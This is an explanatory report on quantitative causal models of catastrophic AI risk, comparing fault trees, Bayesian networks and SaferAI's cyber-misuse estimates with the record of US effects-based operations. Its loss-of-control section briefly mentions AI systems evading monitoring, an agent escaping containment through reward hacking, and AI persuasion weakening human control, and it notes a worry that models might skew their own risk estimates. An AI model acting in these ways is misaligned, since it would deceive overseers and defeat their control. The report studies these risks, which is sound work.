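# Quantitative causal models of catastrophic AI risk, tested against the history of effects-based operations

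## Causal risk models and effects-based operations in brief

A causal risk model is a diagram of the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, with a probability or a quantity attached to each step. Engineers have drawn such diagrams for missiles and nuclear reactors for decades. Researchers now draw them for artificial intelligence (AI). They set out how an AI system might help cause, for example, an epidemic or the collapse of a power grid, estimate each step, and multiply the estimates to get an overall figure. The question for this report is how far to trust that figure.

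In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the European Union asks developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk modelling using "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define those methods. There is no record of AI catastrophes to check the results against, so it helps to look at another field where people reasoned about human behaviour in causal chains and then faced the consequences of acting on that reasoning. The US military did this from the 1990s to 2008, under the name "effects-based operations".

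### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from a single unwanted outcome, which engineers call the top event, and works back to the events that could produce it. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, dates the technique to a 1961 study of a missile launch control system. Two kinds of junction, or gate, hold the tree together. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. For two inputs, A and B, the formulas are:

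- AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)
- OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

P(B given A) is the probability that B happens if A does. If A and B are independent, meaning that whether one happens does not change the probability of the other, the AND formula simplifies to P(A) × P(B). The OR formula subtracts the probability that both happen because adding P(A) and P(B) counts it twice.

AND and OR gates differ in meaning as well as in arithmetic. In the *Fault Tree Handbook* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) insist that only an AND gate expresses causation. Its inputs together cause its output, whereas the inputs to an OR gate are more specific descriptions of the output. For example, "the valve is closed through human error" is a more specific description of "the valve is closed". An analyst who finds a cause passing through an OR gate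 has probably left out an AND gate. In an AI risk model, "an AI system helps an attacker to write malicious software" does not describe a specific way that "the attack succeeds", so it belongs under an AND gate with the other conditions the attack needs to succeed.

Now take a top event that occurs if (A and B) or C. The handbook has a plumbing version: two pumps feed a reactor through one valve, and no water arrives if both pumps fail (A and B) or if the valve fails closed (C). Suppose that the three events are independent and that over one year A has a probability of 0.1, B of 0.2 and C of 0.01. Then:

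- P(A and B) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- P(top event) = 0.02 + 0.01 − (0.02 × 0.01) = 0.0298

The result is about 0.03, or a 3 percent chance that the top event happens within the year. Adding 0.02 and 0.01 gives nearly the same answer. Engineers call this shortcut the rare-event approximation, and it slightly overestimates the probability.

The example has two minimal cut sets, {A, B} and {C}. A minimal cut set is a set of failures that is sufficient for the top event but would not be if any member were removed. The pair {A, B} contributes about two thirds of the total probability, even though C can cause the top event alone. Halving the probability of B would reduce the total to about 0.02, while halving that of C would reduce it only to about 0.025. Jahanian works through a larger case, an industrial safety system with seven components and seven minimal cut sets. The top event has a probability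 of about 0.000045, and about 95% of that comes from the joint failure of the two valves that should contain the hazard, so an engineer would know to look at those valves first.

Cut sets also guard against a multiplication error that arises when the same event appears in several places on a tree. Vesely and colleagues draw a tree whose top event needs two intermediate events, E1 and E2. E1 occurs if any of A, B or C occurs. E2 occurs if C occurs, or if A and B both do. E1 therefore occurs whenever E2 does, so the top event has the same probability as E2, which is 0.0298 with the probabilities above. Multiplying that by the probability of E1, 0.287, would give 0.0086, less than a third of the correct figure. Rewriting the tree as its cut sets, which are again {A, B} and {C}, removes the error.

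### Where the numbers come from

In engineering, the inputs usually come from component records. Jahanian's sensors fail at a rate of five per hundred million hours, technicians test them every four years, and repairs take eight hours. From these figures, he calculates a probability of about 0.0009 that a given sensor is not working.

Few steps towards an AI catastrophe have a record like that. Jackson and colleagues list three sources that modellers draw on: experiments, historical data and expert judgment. If A in the example stood for "an AI system can guide a novice through a certain task", its 0.1 might come from a benchmark or a trial with volunteers. If B stood for "somebody makes the attempt this year", its 0.2 might come from incident reports. C is an unprecedented event, so its 0.01 could only come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from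 specialists.

Jackson and colleagues describe a weakness in each source. Benchmarks are better evidence that a capability exists than of how likely anyone is to use it. Incidents are reported selectively, and the reports rarely establish how much of an attack was carried out by AI. Experts struggle when they have no data to calibrate on. A figure of 0.03 looks the same whichever source it came from. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) favours quantification but warns against giving numbers extra weight because they look precise.

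The shape of the tree is also a matter of judgment. Vesely and colleagues describe a fault tree as a qualitative model that is convenient to quantify and that covers only the faults the analyst finds most credible.

### Event trees and Bayesian networks

An event tree runs in the opposite direction. It starts from one initiating event and branches forward through what may follow, usually through yes-or-no questions. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a developer releases a model without adequate safeguards, and the model can devise very convincing phishing schemes (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords). The branches depend on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they do not, whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The end states range from minor disruption to a widespread failure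 of the power grid.

The probability of an end state is the product of the probabilities along its branch, each conditional on the answers before it. If A were the initiating event in the small example and B the next question, the branch "A, then B" would have a probability of 0.02 and "A, then no B" a probability of 0.08. Engineers often combine the two kinds of tree, using an event tree to show the order in which safeguards come into play and a fault tree at each fork to calculate the probability that the safeguard fails. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both.

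A Bayesian network is a loop-free diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized these networks. In the small example, arrows would run from A, B and C to the top event, and a table would replace the gates. The table would give the top event a probability of 1 if C occurs or if A and B both occur, and 0 otherwise. The modeller can then relax the fault tree's fixed assumptions. If A and B are usually enough to cause the top event without C, the 1 for that case can become 0.7. If A makes B more likely, the modeller can add an arrow from A to B and give B one probability if A has happened and another if it has not. Setting both to 0.2 makes B independent of A again, as in the original tree.

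The network can also be used to update probabilities on new evidence. Learning that A has happened raises the probability of the top event from 0.03 to about 0.21. If we learn only that the top event has happened, the probability that C occurred is about one in three.

Because of this flexibility, a yes-or-no variable with ten such variables pointing to it needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, which somebody has to supply. The ban on loops matters more for AI. Attackers and defenders react to each other, and a plain Bayesian network cannot represent this without extensions such as a separate copy of each variable for each period. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 specialists and found no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk.

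### The AI pathways at issue

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) sorts the routes to an AI catastrophe by the role of human intention. In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, as when terrorists seek its help in making a pathogen. In loss of control, which the paper classes as a type of accident, a highly capable system pursues goals that its developers did not intend and gathers resources until people can no longer correct it. In slower social processes, economic and political forces interact to produce a harm that no one chose, for instance when competition drives companies to cut corners on safety.

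Quantified models so far deal mostly with misuse. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates uplift, the increase in a risk due to AI, separately for the success rate of cyberattacks, their number, and the size and defences of the victims within reach. Loss of control has received some attention, including fault trees for a takeover by a superintelligent system, but the slower processes have received very little. Koessler and Schuett doubt that fault trees and event trees on their own can yield deep insight into any of these catastrophes, because the causes include political and social interactions as well as component failures.

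### Effects-based operations

Effects-based operations (EBO) are a form of military planning that chooses actions by their expected effects on the enemy as a system. The U.S. *Joint Forces Command Glossary*, in a version archived in 2004, defines EBO as a process for obtaining a desired strategic outcome through the combined use of military and nonmilitary means. The planner links actions to effects and effects to objectives. Some effects are direct, such as the destruction of a headquarters. Others are indirect and occur through an intermediate step, as when the loss of that headquarters disrupts units far below it. Davis (2001), in *Effects-Based Operations*, a study for the research institute RAND, includes probability in his definition, under which planners should consider the full range of direct, indirect and cascading effects, which actions may achieve "with different degrees of probability".

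Effects-based planning resembles causal risk modeling. A planner who wants an enemy government to give up a province works back through whatever would make its leaders decide to do so, much as an engineer building a fault tree works back from a meltdown they want to prevent. But in both military planning and AI risk, important steps depend on human decisions. An air strike has its strategic effect only if leaders, soldiers or civilians react as the planner expects. An AI system that can help design a pathogen leads to an epidemic only if someone decides to use it and others fail to stop them. Pumps and valves don't make decisions, so the good record of fault trees in engineering cannot settle whether causal models work for AI risk.

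EBO was also tried in practice, while AI risk models have yet to go through a comparable trial. By 2001 Davis could describe EBO as an influential movement with followers well beyond the air force officers who had started it. Allies also took an interest. *Effects-Based Approaches to Operations* (English and Coombs, 2008) collected Canadian views for Canada's defence department. NATO and many partner nations adopted the vocabulary, though NATO's version differed from the American one, and Israel's army drew on EBO in its 2006 war with Hezbollah. In 2008 Joint Forces Command, whose own glossary had defined the term, stopped using and promoting it.

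### Quantify, reject prediction, or rely on experience

Three positions compete over what to do with a figure like the 0.03 above.

One is to quantify. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the frequency with which a chain of events begins, times the probability that it runs to the end, times the resulting harm. Murray and colleagues argue that a number can be compared with a risk threshold, a level at which a developer or regulator must act, and that it is easier for events to refute than a word like "significantly". On this view 0.03 is a provisional estimate. The modeller replaces each input with a range, computes the spread of results, and revises the inputs as evidence comes in. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

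Another is to reject prediction. General James Mattis, who led Joint Forces Command when it dropped EBO, wrote in his 2008 *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* that the variables in war are infinite and the enemy is smart and adaptive, so "it is not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome of an action". If B in the example is a choice by an opponent who can see that A has happened and change plans, no amount of data will pin down the 0.2, and a wider range around it only hides the problem. Mattis did accept effects-based thinking for closed systems such as power grids and railways, where planners can measure what an attack has done. His objection therefore applies much more strongly to diagrams whose steps depend on an opponent's choices than to diagrams of closed systems.

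The remaining position is to rely on experienced judgment, including tacit judgment, which follows rules that the person judging cannot fully state. Davis found that many officers merely tolerated models and, when devising new ways of operating, were more comfortable with human war games, in which people play the opposing sides. He thought this attitude was somewhat unfair to the modellers and that human war games were not enough by themselves. Mattis also relied on the art of command and a clear statement of the commander's intent. A defender of this position would ask someone who has handled many similar situations to judge the situation as a whole, without insisting that they split the answer into A, B and C.

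These positions overlap more than they seem to. Murray and colleagues take many of their inputs from experts, so they disagree with advocates of expert judgment largely over whether experts should have to break their judgments into probabilities that other people can inspect. A person can also share Mattis's doubts about prediction without sharing his confidence in commanders, since an opponent who adapts can act in ways that neither a veteran nor a model predicted. Nobody has yet handled an AI catastrophe of the kind in question, so it is also far from clear whose experience would count.

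## The case for putting numbers on AI catastrophe pathways

Developers of advanced AI mostly manage catastrophic risk by testing what their models can do. If a model passes a certain level of capability, the developer adds safeguards or delays its release. People who want to quantify risk accept that these tests are useful but argue that a capability is only the source of a risk. Murray and colleagues, who developed their method at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, note that a capability score leaves out who would misuse the model, whom they would target and what else would have to happen for harm to occur. A developer who adds a safeguard after a worrying score cannot tell from the score how much risk the safeguard has removed, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

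Vague wording in the thresholds adds to the problem. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) compares the cyber thresholds that AI companies had published by 2025. Amazon's referred to "material uplift", Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift" and Google's to "sufficient uplift", without clear definitions. Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. A few companies had been more specific. Magic, which builds AI for programming, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI proposed a doubling of productivity on key hacking tasks in a 2023 draft, but later dropped it.

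Jackson and colleagues also criticise the common practice of comparing a new model only with earlier AI systems. If ten models in a row each raised a risk by 10%, the risk would grow to about 2.6 times its original level, though none of the models would look much worse than the one before.

Numerical predictions are easier to refute than verbal ones. Murray and colleagues would review a model's inputs if it predicted a tenfold rise in damage and consistent figures showed none. Numbers also make it possible to compare AI with other hazards. US aviation guidance, for instance, requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, a limit that can't be applied to a risk described only as "high".

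Perhaps the best argument for numbers is that they expose disagreement. Two specialists may both call a risk high when one means a probability of 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 1,000. If each writes down a figure for every step, they can see whether they differ over the number of attackers or over how much AI helps at a particular step, and then look for evidence on that point. This works even if the figures are poor, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives it as a reason for publishing estimates that are still very uncertain.

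It does not follow that anyone can produce a total worth acting on. That depends on the method.

### How SaferAI builds a risk model

Murray and colleagues proceed in six steps, which they have tested mainly on cyberattacks. For deliberate misuse, they split the first term of their risk calculation, the frequency of attacks, into two factors:

Expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per successful attempt

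They make this split because AI could tempt new people to try, and could also let existing attackers work faster.

The modellers began by choosing scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possibilities in cybersecurity, far too many to model in detail. They narrowed these to nine by discarding combinations that were unrealistic, historically rare or nearly identical to others, and those where they expected AI to make little difference.

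The modellers then split each scenario into factors that someone could estimate. The probability of success takes the most work to estimate, because an attack has several steps that must all succeed. The modellers multiply the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the one before, as on a branch of an event tree.

SaferAI takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 objectives. Finer steps are easier to match to a test of AI capability, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have drawbacks. An expert estimating whether a group would get into a network can draw on how such attempts have turned out by any route, but an estimate for one specific route leaves out the others. Experts may also picture different routes, in which case the product of their estimates may not describe any possible attack. The modellers therefore stop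 splitting a step when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds. This concedes a point to advocates of experienced judgment, who object to splitting for much the same reason.

The third step is to set a baseline, meaning the risk if attackers had no useful AI. One of the nine scenarios covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals lock a victim's files until the victim pays. The modellers used incident reports, industry surveys and expert review to estimate that 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of attempts succeed, and that each success does about $0.8 million of damage. This gives total damage of about $102 million a year. As a rough check, they scaled up the ransom income implied by these figures to all such criminals and got about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million that the analysis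 firm Chainalysis had reported for 2024.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether expert review catches errors. They gave one reviewer twelve probabilities to assess, having falsified three of them along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person working in a field with plenty of records.

Next, the modellers look for indicators, which are measurements of an AI system relevant to each factor. They mostly use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), because these are inexpensive and work for any model. SaferAI considered two dozen cyber benchmarks and kept two. Cybench contains 40 competition-style hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them. Some factors fit neither benchmark. For example, SaferAI ties the size of ransom payments to Cybench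 but concedes that payments probably have little to do with either.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

The fifth step, estimating uplift, relies most heavily on judgment. No data connect benchmark scores to the success rate of real attacks, so experts have to estimate the relationship. The modellers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five that cover the range. For each task, they ask the experts how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a given step of the attack with full access to an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. A model counts as able to solve a task if it does so more than nine times out of ten.

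Suppose the experts put the probability of a step at 0.30 without AI, 0.40 with a model that can solve the second task, and 0.50 with one that can solve the third. A new model whose score falls halfway between those two tasks gets a probability of 0.45. The experts' estimates form a curve, and as long as it still holds, nobody needs to consult them again when a new model comes out. The benchmark only determines the model's position along the curve, so the 0.45 is still the experts' judgment and not a measurement.

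The experts answer through a version of the Delphi method, a procedure for pooling opinion over several rounds. Each gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those limits. They answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, then answer again.

The last step combines the experts' answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values many times to show the spread of results. On each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It uses one expert per run because someone who thinks AI is very useful to attackers will tend to give high figures throughout. Mixing experts within a run would let high and low figures cancel out and make the result look more certain than it is.

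The resulting range describes the experts' uncertainty about average annual harm, not how much harm varies from year to year, so it can miss rare, very large losses. Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate risk where such losses make up much of the total, and they recommend modelling them separately. This is a serious gap in a method meant to cover catastrophes, and it is separate from the method's simplifying assumptions about independence and omitted causes.

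### The experts and their simulated colleagues

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists for its Delphi study, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only one scenario, ransomware against smaller businesses. Even so, each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, and give a range and reasons for each one. The process took weeks or months.

The experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than over probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the difference between quantities and probabilities may be an artefact, since probabilities cannot exceed 1 and quantities have no such limit.

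*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also examines whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they should if they know their peers disagree. The average correlation between distance from the average and width of range was 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. One expert apparently overlooked the no-AI baseline and gave a figure a third its size, and one gave the same answer for all five tasks on a factor. Such mistakes matter because each of the nine experts supplies about a ninth of the simulation runs.

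For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the human panel with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it prompted to answer as five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values. The language model also estimated the ransomware scenario, which allows a comparison with the nine people who estimated it.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%, and these gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were all 70% lower, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 times the human figure, or about one thirty-seventh. The actual gap in estimated uplift was smaller, but it could still exceed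 a factor of ten.

The two groups also expressed uncertainty differently. The human experts' results had longer tails for more capable AI, which makes sense for systems that nobody had yet seen. The simulated experts showed no clear pattern. They sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, although they had been told that it could solve all the easier ones too.

### What the nine cyber models found

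The scenarios range from phishing by lone amateurs to espionage by a leading state's cyber unit. Those in between are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that knock a service offline, ransomware against smaller and larger companies, and sabotage of smaller and larger electricity utilities. SaferAI estimated each scenario for three levels of AI: little or none, the best available in October 2025, and a hypothetical model that could solve every task in the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks. The October 2025 level corresponded to solving 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and AI has advanced a great deal since. All the estimates assume that attackers can get around the model's safeguards, and they leave out any new defences.

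With October 2025 AI, expected annual damage exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing. With the hypothetical model, the totals were higher still.

No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios. Because the factors multiply, SaferAI compared them by their logarithms. On this measure, if AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, the chance of success would account for two thirds of the eightfold rise. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts' explanation was that criminals would still lack the infrastructure for many more attempts and would run a greater risk of arrest.

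For ransomware against smaller businesses, the simulated experts' answers led to these ranges:

| | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2025 AI** | | | |
| Number of criminal groups | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Probability of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Total damage per year | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
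| **AI that solves both benchmarks** | | | |
| Number of criminal groups | 5 | 18 | 64 |
| Attempts per group per year | 72 | 250 | 712 |
| Probability of success | 1.3% | 4.4% | 18% |
| Total damage per year | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the range for October 2025 AI is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely value, $103 million, is close to the $102 million baseline, but this does not mean that AI made no difference. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is well above it. SaferAI measures uplift by comparing the average with AI to the average without.

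That choice affects the two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce the damage, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the reduction came from how the average is calculated. For quantities, SaferAI uses a distribution with an average of (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If the baseline for some factor has a most likely value of 1 and a range from 0.5 to 10, its average is about 2.4. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 1 but narrows the range to between 0.5 and 2, the average drops to about 1.1, which more than halves the estimated harm.

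SaferAI found that the simulated experts narrowed the ranges in this way when the baseline was very lopsided. So the two apparent reductions are weak evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers, and the same narrowing may have lowered the totals elsewhere.

The phishing result needs similar caution. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access, so the simulated experts had to infer an AI model's skill at writing deceptive messages from its ability to solve hacking puzzles and find software flaws. Their conclusion is plausible because language models write fluent and personal messages, but the benchmark scores provide little evidence for it.

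*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage and suggests relative comparisons instead, such as which risks to address first. Even relative comparisons may be unreliable between whole scenarios, because the totals depend on the quantities over which the human and simulated experts differed most. Comparing the steps within one attack seems safer, because it depends on probabilities, on which the experts mostly agreed.

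Simulated experts can agree with human ones and still be wrong, though. In an earlier test, the simulated experts' reasoning closely matched that of only one of two human groups, so the result of such a comparison depends on which humans are chosen. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because a language model would be estimating the dangers of systems like itself. They worry that more capable models might recognise what their answers are for and skew them. Because there are so few human experts, they do not rule out using simulated ones, but they want people to oversee them.

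### Broad bands and threshold networks

A range that spans a factor of 200 raises the question of whether precise inputs are worth the trouble. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues avoid them in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). As Murray and colleagues describe it, their framework sorts likelihood and severity into broad bands that span orders of magnitude and combines them into one of ten risk levels. It uses a simple chain for likelihood:

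P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

An assessor who is unsure whether a probability is 0.02 or 0.05 can often put both in the same band. This suits the quality of the evidence, but it makes progress harder to see, so bands are better for sorting risks than for judging a particular safeguard. If each band covers a factor of ten, and a risk is equally likely to sit anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, a safeguard that halves the risk will leave it in the same band about seven times out of ten.

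The framework also searches for hazards more widely than SaferAI does. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, areas of knowledge, means of acting on the world and areas of possible impact. They trace pathways forward from the system to the harm and backward from the harm. Murray and colleagues object that this may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, but their own nine detailed scenarios cover only part of cyber risk, and the selection favours attacks that have happened before.

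Jackson and colleagues note that a yes-or-no capability test treats a model just below the threshold as safe and one just above it as dangerous. They propose a Bayesian network that would estimate how close a model is to an intolerable level of risk and update the estimate as evidence comes in. Its builders would break down the elements that companies' thresholds have in common, such as the attacker's skill and the degree of automation, into variables that someone can monitor. One variable can apply to several scenarios, so the builders do not have to identify the right scenario at the outset.

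The modeller gives an expert's opinion a weight by treating it as equivalent to a certain number of past cases. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of some step at 20% and the modeller treats this as equivalent to 10 cases, of which 2 succeeded. If 5 of the next 10 real attempts succeed, the estimate becomes 7 out of 20, or 35%. If the modeller had treated the opinion as equivalent to 90 cases, the same evidence would move the estimate only to 23 out of 100. Someone still has to choose the weight, but it makes explicit how much evidence would be needed to overrule the expert.

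SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but simpler ones that can calculate little beyond the probability of a successful attack. They cannot, for example, calculate how likely one step is to succeed if another has. The network that Jackson and colleagues propose could do this and include defensive measures as separate variables, but it would need many more probabilities. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to begin with small or medium-sized networks for a few critical thresholds. No network can determine how much risk is intolerable, and they note that there are no widely agreed criteria for this.

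### Biological risk and loss of control

Cyberattacks are an easy risk to quantify because they happen constantly and companies keep records of them. Even the most damaging of SaferAI's scenarios, a blackout affecting about a million electricity customers, is much less severe than the catastrophes that worry people most.

Biological attacks are much rarer than ransomware attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes to apply SaferAI's method to them and finds that it would have to rely mostly on the Delphi study. There is no database of biological attacks comparable to the records of software flaws and breaches, so experts would have to reason about attacks that have never occurred. The panel would need people who understand biological weapons and biodefence as well as people who can interpret AI test results. The calculation would take the same form as for ransomware, but there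 would be much less evidence for its inputs.

The early precedent for modeling loss of control is a fault tree that Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published in 2017. It shows how combinations of events and conditions could lead an AI that repeatedly improves itself to become superintelligent and cause a catastrophe, and where people could intervene. Barrett and Baum offered it as a foundation for quantitative work.

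Murray and colleagues believe their method can extend to loss of control, because it also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They acknowledge that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense. Without AI, the risk of losing control of an AI is zero, so multiplying that baseline can't give the risk with AI. The experts would have to estimate the absolute size of the risk with no history to start from.

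Loss of control may not follow a sequence of steps. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) attributes the progress on cyberattacks to a standard breakdown of attacks and decades of intelligence on them. For loss of control, it prefers two methods from safety engineering that do not assign a probability to each step. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis maps who or what is supposed to control a system and looks for ways their actions could make it unsafe. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method looks at how ordinary variations in everyday work can add up to a hazard when nothing has clearly failed. For example, staff might approve an AI system's requests a little faster each month. This would be hard to represent in a fault tree because oversight does not fail at any particular point.

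Other work from 2026 does divide loss of control into parts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates outcomes that follow a large AI-related catastrophe from those that do not, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. In simplified form:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the probability that humanity avoids every existential outcome if the catastrophe happens. The formula is useful mainly because it shows what a model of sudden disasters would leave out, since even a perfect estimate of the first term would give no information about the second.

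*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) starts from the AI model's behaviour. It distinguishes a misaligned motive, the capability to cause harm and the ability to evade monitoring, and divides these into 13 aspects for testing. If a disaster required all three factors, they would be joined by an AND gate. To estimate the probability of a disaster, a modeller would still have to connect behaviour in tests to behaviour in the world, just as SaferAI's experts had to connect puzzle scores to real attacks. Simulation cannot supply that connection. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), which simulates an AI agent escaping its restrictions, describes all its parameters as modelling assumptions.

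Experts may disagree about which pathways are riskiest. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) reports a study in which participants ranked five scenarios where an AI system's persuasion weakens human control. Nearly every scenario received every rank, from most to least risky, from at least one participant. An average ranking would have hidden this disagreement. Proponents argue that numbers are valuable because they expose disagreement. By that argument, the spread of answers and the reasons behind them are more useful here than any single figure.

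## How effects-based operations were meant to work, and how they performed

Effects-based operations grew out of dissatisfaction with how the US military measured success. Air planners had long judged a campaign by how many of its assigned tasks the crews completed, a standard the air force called "bombs on target". Wagenhals and Levis, in *Course of Action Development and Evaluation*, point out that this measure can fail to reflect the campaign's purpose, because a force can hit every target on its list and leave the enemy's behaviour unchanged. Davis traces the movement's passion to young air force officers who were appalled by the ineffective use of airpower in Vietnam. By 1990 some of them were senior enough to plan a war differently.

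### The enemy as a system

Colonel John Warden of the US Air Force supplied much of the theory. He described an enemy state as five connected systems, drawn as concentric rings. Leaders were at the centre, followed by essential industries such as electricity and oil, then transport, then the population, with the armed forces on the outside. Armies had traditionally fought their way in from the outer ring, but Warden wanted to strike the inner rings directly.

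He was more cautious about predicting people than this ambition suggests. In a 1995 article, *The Enemy as a System*, he treated an enemy's strength as the product of its physical means and its morale. He thought planners could in principle know the physical means but could not predict morale. He therefore advised them to attack the physical side, because an enemy with almost no physical means would have almost no strength, whatever its morale.

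David Deptula, who had worked for Warden and helped plan the 1991 Gulf air campaign, made the best-known case for the approach in *Effects-Based Operations: Change in the Nature of Warfare* (2001). He argues that controlling a system takes less force than destroying it. His example is the air defence network around Baghdad. Shutting down the power grid that supplies it would take far fewer bombs than destroying every radar, missile site and command post, and would leave more bombs for other targets.

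A fault tree shows why this can work. A network that needs electricity, radars and command posts will fail if it loses any one of them, so losing electricity is by itself a minimal cut set. The planner looks for the cut set that takes the least effort to bring about. If the missile sites have their own generators, the attacker must knock out both the grid and the generators, which takes more effort. How much effort the attacker saves therefore depends on whether the fault tree is correct.

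Advocates also answered the objection that enemies adapt by proposing to strike too fast for adaptation to help. Deptula compared older air campaigns to Christmas lights wired in series, where electricity has to pass through each bulb to reach the next. Bombers had to destroy the early-warning radars, then the airfields, then the missile sites, before they could safely reach the targets that mattered most. He wanted to attack all the vital systems at once, like lights wired in parallel. In his account, the coalition damaged Iraq's systems too fast for Iraq to repair them or find substitutes. This is a serious argument, but it applies only until the enemy has had time to adapt, so it helps much less in a war that lasts for years.

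### Planning the air war of 1991

Days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Warden's staff at the Pentagon began work on the first plan for the Gulf War, an air campaign called Instant Thunder. The plan did not follow the theory. Thirty years later, Deptula recalled in *Planning and Executing the Desert Storm Air Campaign* that its opening attack still aimed at destruction.

Intelligence officers had told the planners that two centres controlled all of Iraq's air defences. Each had two bunkers under 37 feet of concrete, rock and earth. Destroying one bunker would take eight heavy bombs, dropped one after another into the same hole, so each centre needed 16 bombs. An F-117 stealth aircraft carried two, so the plan sent eight aircraft to each centre, using all 16 F-117s then available.

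At the end of August, Deptula read a detailed report on the Iraqi network. The network had four such centres, not two, and each was linked to between three and five smaller centres that could take over its work. The original method would have needed 64 bombs for the main centres alone, twice what the 16 aircraft could carry, and the smaller centres would still have kept the network running.

The next day, in the planning room in Riyadh, Deptula imagined a bomb going off at the other end of the building. The planners might survive, but they would leave. He realised that the attack needed only to stop the Iraqi operators from working, not destroy their bunkers. The commander of the F-117s told him that 34 of the 35 bombs his crews had dropped so far had been direct hits. Deptula rewrote the plan to use one bomb each on most of the air defence facilities, so the same aircraft could attack far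 more of them.

The episode illustrates both the appeal and the risk of effects-based thinking. The planners' first causal model of the network was wrong because it left out half the main centres and all the backups. A successful attack on everything in the model would not have produced the intended effect. Deptula caught the mistake because somebody had documented how the network was connected and he had time to read the document. The new plan also relied on a small, very safe assumption about human behaviour, that people leave a damaged building.

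### From power stations to leaders

Joint Forces Command, which ran the US military's experiments with new ways of fighting, took the idea much further. Its planners wanted to influence leaders and whole societies, which required knowing far more about the enemy than the layout of its power lines.

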